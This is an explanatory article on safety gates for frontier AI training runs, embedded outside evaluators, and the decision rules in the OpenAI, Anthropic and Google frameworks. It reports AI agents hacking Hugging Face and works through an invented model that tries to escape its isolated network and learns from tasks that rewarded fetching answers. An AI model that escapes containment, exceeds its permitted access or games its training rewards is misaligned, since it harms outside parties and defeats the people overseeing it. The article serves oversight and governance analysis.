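# Embedded Evaluators and Safety Gates on Frontier AI Training

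## What a training gate is and what embedded evaluators were meant to add

A safety gate on AI training is a rule that a stage of development may not begin or continue until stated safety conditions hold. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can place such gates before or during training, or between training and use. An embedded evaluator is a person from an outside organisation who works inside one of these companies and has continuing access to its systems and staff. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised the same kind of access.

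The idea that a failed test should stop work is older than these commitments. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett observed that new and sometimes dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale up their models, and proposed that developers test for such capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. They meant this for several developers acting together, but a single company can adopt the same kind of rule.

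### Where a developer can stop

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A run lasts days to months, and the earliest point at which a developer can stop is before it starts. No new model exists yet, so staff have to judge from the previous model's behaviour, the planned training tasks and the security of the computers. Stopping here wastes the least work.

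During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint while training continues and stop the run if the result is bad. Checkpoints matter especially in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. If those tasks involve writing and running code, the model is already acting on real computers before training ends.

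The developer may next want to use the unreleased model internally, for example to write code or do research. Stopping before this internal deployment keeps the model away from the company's own systems and from building its successor.

The last opportunity comes before release to customers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes two things a developer might do after worrying test results: make the model decline certain requests from the general public, or postpone the release. Such refusals guard against misuse by customers but do little about a model that misbehaves while its developer is still testing it. A gate only at release would have come too late to prevent a July 2026 incident that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model when its agents worked together to break into Hugging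 Face, an outside platform for AI developers.

### The five parts of a gate

A working gate consists of a test, a trigger, a person who decides, a hold, and a condition for resuming.

Suppose a developer is three weeks into a reinforcement learning run. To test the latest checkpoint, the developer's in-house evaluation team gives it 200 programming tasks on an isolated network. In nine of them, the model tries to reach a computer outside the network.

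The trigger is the result that activates the gate. Before the run began, the company wrote down that it would have to decide whether to stop if the model tried to leave the network in more than 1% of tasks. The model tried in nine of 200 tasks, or 4.5%, well above the threshold. If nobody had written down a number, the staff would now be arguing about how much misbehaviour is too much, with three weeks of expensive training at stake.

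In this company the head of safety decides. She reads the nine transcripts and finds that in two of them the model had only followed a broken link in the task instructions. That leaves seven attempts, or 3.5%, which is still above the limit, so she orders a stop. The trigger is a number, but deciding which attempts count takes judgement. A more lenient reader might have excused seven attempts, leaving 1%, at which the trigger no longer applies.

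Her order must include a hold, which specifies what stops. She suspends that training run and bars employees from using the checkpoint for their own work. Other runs continue, and researchers may still study the checkpoint. She could have chosen a narrower hold that blocked only internal deployment, or a wider one that also stopped every other run with the same training tasks.

The engineers then look for the cause and find that one group of training tasks gave full marks to a model that fetched the answer from somewhere else instead of working it out. They remove those tasks, go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on them, and continue training from there. They resume normal work only after a clean retest on new tasks.

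A clean retest is stronger evidence when it includes more tasks. If the true rate of escape attempts is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a reasonable upper bound on the true rate after a clean result. For 200 tasks the bound is about 1.5%, which is above the company's own limit of 1%. The team would need about 300 clean tasks to bring it just under 1%. A company can therefore set a condition for resuming training that is laxer than its trigger for pausing without noticing.

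Even clean results on 300 tasks are evidence only about behaviour on tasks of that kind. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary more as testing moves from a single model to several agents working together. An in-house team that tests agents one at a time might miss how they would behave in a group.

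Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that can inform the decision to release a model. Without a gate, developers can keep training or using the model throughout that cycle. A gate bars them from starting the next stage of work while the cycle continues.

### Who does the testing

The in-house team in the example consists of employees who can see the training data, checkpoints and internal records, and can start testing at any stage. But they report to the company's management, which has an interest in finishing the model and controls what the public learns about it. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has this control over its own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years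 to Understand His Models*).

According to NPR, outside testers bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system. But a tester who receives a finished model shortly before release lacks its history. In the invented case, she would receive a model that the engineers had already repaired. She could check whether it still tries to leave an isolated network, but she could not learn from the model alone that it once did so, that the head of safety set two transcripts aside, or that the company considered 200 clean tasks enough to resume. If she found something serious, the company could only hold back the release, because the training and perhaps months of internal use would already have happened.

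An embedded evaluator would be in the building during the training run. The Indian Express reports that Amodei promised these evaluators desks, access badges, company laptops, and tools and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. This is usually called "employee-like access". With it, an evaluator could read all nine transcripts and ask why two of them did not count. She could check the computing records to confirm that training stopped. She could also notice if someone raised the limit from 1% to 5% the day after the test, which could not be detected by examining the finished model.

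An embedded evaluator is more independent than the in-house team and has more time and access than a pre-release tester. These advantages don't improve the tests themselves. If the 200 tasks fail to bring out a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator who checks whether the company followed its procedure will still find that it did. To do more, she would have to design and run her own tests, which requires computing power and the freedom to choose what to examine.

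### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. By pacing he means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies had already used the phrase in July, when they signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it too, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic endorsed it, citing a need for tools to slow development deliberately so that society can prepare.

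Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that he believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He argues that, left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, which he treats as a warning for every developer rather than one company's failure. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same inclinations and greater capabilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for the timetable, which rests on how fast he expects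 capabilities to grow.

He also responds to the objection that developers would have no good use for the extra time. He thinks researchers would have had little to study in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models do show the behaviour that worries him, so he thinks even one or two more years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express lists the uses he has in mind, including better operations inside the companies, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His case for pacing therefore depends on developers spending the extra time on safety.

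The plan has three steps, which Amodei does not insist on taking strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer gives a team from outside the company continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle to such agreements, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the plan includes an antitrust waiver.
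- Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The same column counts four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The embedded evaluators verify that the company adheres to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. They help assess alignment both in finished models and in "training pipelines and processes". A pipeline here is the data, tasks, scoring rules and software that together produce a model. In the invented case, the tasks that rewarded fetching the answer were a fault in the pipeline, and an evaluator who looked there might have found it before the model learned from it.

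Amodei calls this step the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable, and he cites bank supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training a new model looks from the outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The column uses this point to argue against an international speed limit, but it applies just as well to a company's promise to stop a training run. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too have little reason to believe such a promise unless somebody inside can confirm it.

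Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He writes that such pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping training altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". His position is compatible with a gate that stops a particular run for a few weeks, since the developer's other work can continue and the run can resume.

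### Altman's pledge and the power to stop

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express, and added that the subject had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India. His pledge matches the first step of Amodei's plan but does not endorse the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Whether OpenAI has since kept the pledge is disputed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November fall short.

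Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer xAI, also backed Amodei but had a narrower measure in mind. He thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, Outlook India reports. Such a gate would apply only to release, so training and internal use would continue.

Amodei's commitment and Altman's promise to match it concern inspection. Evaluators would verify, report on and help assess what a company does. The commitment does not give them the right to order a hold, and it does not require training to wait for their consent. Amodei comes closest to such a requirement when he uses the word "confirm" in his description of pacing. If a company could not proceed until its evaluators had confirmed that its precautions were adequate, they would in effect control a gate, but he does not say there what would happen if they refused. Elsewhere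 in the essay, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he wants governments and developers to formalise embedded evaluation "to better prevent and document internal alignment incidents". Evaluators can help prevent incidents by warning staff, but the passage does not give them authority to overrule staff.

In the invented case, an embedded evaluator could take part in the test and check the trigger, the extent of the hold and the condition for resuming. The head of safety, or whoever is above her, would still make the decision. If the chief executive cancelled the hold on the second day, the evaluator would know almost at once, but the run would continue.

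If a developer ignored its own gate, an embedded evaluator could still report it publicly, which might move customers, employees or legislators to act. Amodei has said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", although Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that both companies later sought considerable control over publication. Public pressure also works slowly, and a model in training can change a good deal in the weeks before a report appears.

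## Who decides to stop a run, and on what grounds

An embedded evaluator can inspect a training run, but only people inside the company can stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written and published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, what precautions it will take and who decides. The frameworks differ in who can overrule whom and how early in a model's development the rules begin to apply.

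### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), employees first run automated tests on a new model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. Employees report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a closer study, sometimes with outside experts. If the model has crossed one, employees write a second report on their planned safeguards, and the group recommends whether to go ahead.

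The group can only recommend. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group. OpenAI states that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but nobody has to send it every disputed finding. If the chief executive dismisses a warning, the committee may find out only if it asks or an employee comes forward.

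This procedure comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the outcomes, and the board committee oversees the process. A review between stages does not by itself interrupt a run already under way.

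### Anthropic

Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), in-house experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect training and release.

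It is unclear what happens if they disagree. The officer's duties include approving decisions about developing or deploying models, based on the risk assessments. On a strict reading, the officer could block a training run by withholding approval. But the policy also gives the final decision to them jointly and has no rule for a deadlock.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, normally receive the report and the internal criticisms after the two have approved it. The board also gets a quarterly account of employees' reports that the company may have broken its own policy. The board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report themselves when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

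*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

### Google DeepMind

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. After later rounds of training, they check whether it has gained significant new abilities. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the ability levels it regards as critical. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. They also estimate the risk that would remain with safeguards in place, and a release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that risk.

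Google does not identify this function in the framework. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that an earlier version named three internal councils that might review a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. The new version has one paragraph on governance, which a commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls thin. In a separate progress report, Google (2026) writes that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that the lab's AGI Futures Council includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The framework gives neither body a role in stopping a training run and does not state who could overrule the unnamed function.

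### Which stages the rules cover

The table sets out what each company requires at each stage.

| | Continuing to train | Using the model internally | Releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls at the High level; a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tests for AI agents that substantially advance the frontier; safeguards before large-scale use if the model reaches High in cybersecurity | Safeguards from the High level upwards |
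| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide in the light of the Risk Report | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use adds significant new risk | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| Google | Protection of the model's parameters | Approval for high-risk uses, once a model crosses a threshold for AI research or for stealth | Approval of the remaining risk |

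Google's rules cover training least. Google requires safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour for release, but it exempts "further development" from them for every dangerous capability on its list. Staff still have to protect the parameters from theft, though Google may judge the existing protection good enough. A model could therefore cross a critical level and continue training.

At Anthropic, the 30 days begin when the company determines that a model already in internal use is riskier than its predecessors. The analysis informs the public about that use but comes too late to prevent it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment not to train without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay development only under certain competitive conditions. OpenAI has the clearest instruction to halt, but it applies only at the highest level of danger. At lower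 levels, OpenAI can choose to test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

### Four strengths of authority

A safety team's influence depends on what it can do when the chief executive disagrees. From the weakest arrangement to the strongest, the team may be able to only advise, take the matter to the board, order a hold that stands unless somebody overrides it in writing, or exercise a veto.

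Suppose the invented company with the 1% limit has resumed its run and tests a later checkpoint on 200 new tasks. The model appears to try to leave the isolated network in three of them, or 1.5%. In one, it sends a single message to an outside address and then returns to its work, and the staff disagree about whether it was trying to get out or checking that the network was up. Without that case, the rate is exactly 1% and the trigger does not apply. Chance could also explain the result, since a model with a true rate of 1% would make three or more attempts in about a third of 200-task tests. The head of safety wants to stop the run. The chief executive has promised the model to customers by the end of the month and wants to continue.

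If the head of safety can only advise, she writes a memo recommending a hold. The chief executive reads it, decides that three attempts are noise, and lets training continue.

If the evaluator has a right to escalate, she takes the disagreement to the board's safety committee. The committee meets nine days later and hears two experts argue about one transcript. It may order a stop or ask for more tests, but by then the model has trained for another nine days and the run may have finished. Escalation is unlikely to stop a fast-moving run in time unless training pauses while the committee decides.

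If she can order a hold that stands unless the chief executive overrides it in writing, the run stops that afternoon. He can restart it by signing a statement explaining why the finding is acceptable. He might sign the next morning. But if the model later does break out, the board will read that statement first, so he may prefer to wait two days for the results of another 300 tasks.

With a veto, she can keep the run stopped until she is satisfied, even if the chief executive thinks her evidence is weak. This best protects the decision from commercial pressure, but it also makes her mistakes the hardest to correct. If the disputed message really was a network check, the company may lose weeks over it.

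If the model had tried to escape in 60 tasks, a sensible chief executive would probably have stopped the run on advice alone. The differences between the four arrangements matter mainly when the evidence is weak, as it often will be in the middle of a run.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a veto or half of a joint decision, depending on how one reads the policy. On paper, Google's governance function has a veto over release, but if its members answer to the executives who want the release, that veto may amount to little more than advice. None of the three companies has adopted a hold that stands unless someone overrides it in writing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but its chief executive does not have to write down why he rejected a recommendation to stop a run.

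The frameworks give outsiders no power to stop a run. OpenAI's group may ask independent experts for an opinion, and Google consults external experts "as needed". Anthropic asks external reviewers for public comments on some of its Risk Reports within 30 days, but their criticism does not suspend anything. The closest thing to an outside veto is the Trust's approval, which Anthropic needs when its argument rests on comparisons with rivals, but the Trust approves a report on the company's risks as a whole rather than a particular training run.

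### Capability thresholds

The grounds for stopping a run can be a capability threshold, an incident, or a missing safety case. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has two such levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can, for example, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

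Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A well-funded team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop such a weapon, and a model crosses CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place.

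Anthropic also has a threshold for the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed of progress squares this yearly factor, because two years of progress fit into one, so it becomes 9 × 9 = 81.

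To guard against false alarms, Anthropic compares the new rate of progress both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models. This makes the threshold a poor trigger for stopping a particular run, because it describes the pace of a whole field over a long period, and no test of one checkpoint can show whether progress has doubled.

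The three escape attempts would not cross any of these thresholds, because the thresholds measure what the model is able to do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI does have a requirement that addresses a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards, but it applies only if the model has already reached High or Critical in some other respect. A company that relied on capability thresholds alone could therefore have no rule requiring it to stop a run in which a moderately capable model repeatedly tried to escape.

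### Incidents

An incident trigger stops a run in response to something the model has done. OpenAI has automated one. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November announcement, describes training on computers without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, the company can also shut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

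An automatic stop halts the run without anyone having to win an argument first. People can argue afterwards about whether to resume, when delay no longer favours those who want to continue. But the trigger responds only if the model gets out of its isolation. In the invented case the isolation held all three times, so training would have carried on. A company that also wants to stop after failed attempts has to count them as incidents and define what an attempt is.

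### Safety cases

Finally, even without a bad result, a run does not proceed if it needs a safety case and nobody has written an adequate one. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (which includes training) and to deploy.

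OpenAI moved towards this position on 28 September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The post sets out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them.

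OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. This makes it hard to use a safety case as a gate. Much depends on who judges it, since reviewers who insist on the rigour of aviation may stop every frontier run, while reviewers who accept whatever the engineers can write may stop none.

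Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had described a similar rule in August. She said staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the company's new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

A safety case for the invented run might justify two more weeks of training as acceptably safe on the grounds that the model rarely tries to leave its network, that the network would contain it if it did, and that monitoring would catch an escape within seconds. The three attempts weaken the claim about the model's behaviour but slightly support the claim about containment, since the network held each time. If engineers have attacked the network and failed to get out, the head of safety could reasonably let the run continue despite the attempts. If the test had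 found no attempts but nobody had ever checked the network, the case would rest entirely on the model's good behaviour, and she might refuse. A safety case can therefore lead to the opposite decision from a simple limit on the number of attempts.

### The burden of proof

A threshold and a safety case also differ in who bears the burden of proof. With a threshold, training continues until someone shows that it is dangerous, whereas with a safety case it does not proceed until someone shows that it is safe.

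These two rules can differ widely, as the three attempts in 200 tasks show. In this example, both rules set the limit at a true rate of 1% and accept a 5% chance of error when the true rate is exactly 1%. *X* is the number of attempts in a test of a model whose true rate is 1%, and *k* is the number that the staff observed.

- "Stop if danger is shown" halts the run only if *P*(*X* ≥ *k*) is at most 5%, which means that so many attempts would be surprising from a model at the limit. For three attempts the probability is about 32%, so training continues. The company would need to see six attempts before it stopped.
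- "Stop unless safety is shown" lets the run continue only if *P*(*X* ≤ *k*) is at most 5%, which means that so few attempts would be surprising from a model at the limit. For three attempts the probability is about 86%, so training stops. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8%.

With 200 tasks, the rules conflict when there are five or fewer attempts. Even zero attempts would fail the stricter rule, because 200 tasks are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. Testing more tasks narrows the range of attempt rates over which the rules conflict. With 1,000 tasks, both rules allow training to continue after four or fewer attempts and stop it after 16 or more, so they conflict only from five to 15.

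The burden of proof also affects who wants those extra 800 tasks. Under "stop if danger is shown", the safety team needs them and has to find the staff and computing power while training continues. Under "stop unless safety is shown", the engineers have to wait for the tests, so they have a reason to fund them. However, this stricter rule will hold up many harmless models.

At OpenAI and Google, the burden of proof shifts when a model crosses a threshold. If a model reaches none of Google's thresholds, Google treats the risk of further development and release as acceptable. Once it crosses one, staff have to show that their precautions are sufficient for the stages the framework covers. OpenAI's procedure is similar, but OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. On that view, a score just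 below the threshold is weak evidence of safety, but it still leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. The September post on safety cases would put the burden on those who want to continue, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. Its policy at the time set a threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, since the report covered much of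 what crossing the threshold would have required. But Anthropic was free to choose this response, and a company under more pressure could have relied on the subjective judgement alone.

### Who controls the threshold

The developer writes the threshold, interprets it and can amend it. The developer could use any of these powers to avoid a stop without openly breaking its own rules.

OpenAI's instruction for the Critical level requires development to halt until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because of this wording, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself. Another passage is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges what is sufficient. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. *OpenAI is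 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the revision was still in progress. The people revising the rules knew they would apply to Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical two weeks after that report.

Companies also have discretion in interpreting their own safety policies. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Google's staff may respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. This can be reasonable, since people learn to ignore alerts that come too early, but the staff who move the threshold have already seen the result that triggered the alert.

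Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between the February 2026 rewrite and July of that year, and three of them changed or clarified a capability threshold. The July version narrowed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic now states that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may well stay steady. The argument is reasonable, but it means that AI could do a large share of the work of building its successors without crossing the threshold.

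An older amendment extended the testing interval in Anthropic's policy from three months to six, after the company found in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and explained that short intervals led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, and the three-day delay did little harm. Still, a company that needed an outside body's approval would have had to defend the extension to someone with no stake in the schedule.

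The companies differ in how hard it is to change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the changes. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the chief executive decides. The chief executive can therefore override the group's advice on a run and also change the rule behind that advice. At Google, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes.

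A developer could remove much of the temptation to change a threshold during a run by applying amendments only to runs that start afterward. None of the three frameworks contains such a rule, so a company that dislikes a test result can change the threshold while the run is still going, although at Anthropic the board would have to agree.

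## What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator needs access to the right records to notice that a developer has changed a threshold mid-run, and her contract determines whether she can tell the public. Anthropic agreed terms on access and publication with one organisation in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four in November.

### The dispute over editorial control

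Anthropic's partner was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they misbehave. METR had worked with both companies before, under more restrictive terms. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. At the top of the post reporting its results, METR (2026) stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had denied claiming to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

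As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Amodei's essay had promised evaluators more freedom than this, and OpenAI had agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract from the companies' existing dealings with evaluators that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

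Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice, it said, was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

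In their replies, Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over newcomers' reports, while OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. But if OpenAI can remove any passage it considers confidential, it may not need that approval to control what evaluators publish.

The talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

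### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Reuters reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff can explain the reasons for a decision, which written records often leave out.

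Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how a model's parameters are arranged and connected) remain off limits, though each could matter to an evaluator. Customer data might reveal misbehaviour that never occurred in tests, and legal privilege might cover part of an internal inquiry after an incident. A new architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read would be both a trade secret and a serious safety concern. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

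METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which largely match the exclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* introduces the list with "such as", so there may be other categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

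Suppose the evaluator in the invented company has these rights. She writes that the model tried to leave its network in nine of 200 tasks, that the head of safety excused two of the attempts, and that a feature of the model's design may explain the rest. The company can remove the passage about the design. It has no grounds for removing the report of the nine attempts, and if it did so anyway, she could tell readers that it had cut a finding for reasons she considered invalid.

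METR already has some practice in judging redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, and an evaluator inside the company can look up some of those answers herself.

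METR holds the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the highest tier, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

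SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but that partnership is still at an early stage and gives Faculty fewer rights than METR has. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

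The lowest tier turns the approval right that Anthropic defended in October into a standing rule. This lets Anthropic suppress a new evaluator's first report entirely, though caution towards an unfamiliar firm is understandable. An evaluator would have to work under this veto before it could publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's approval.

Even METR's access is limited in practice by how much its evaluators can read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that employee-level access comes with as many documents as an employee receives. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up, especially if they also design their own tests.

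### OpenAI's four agreements

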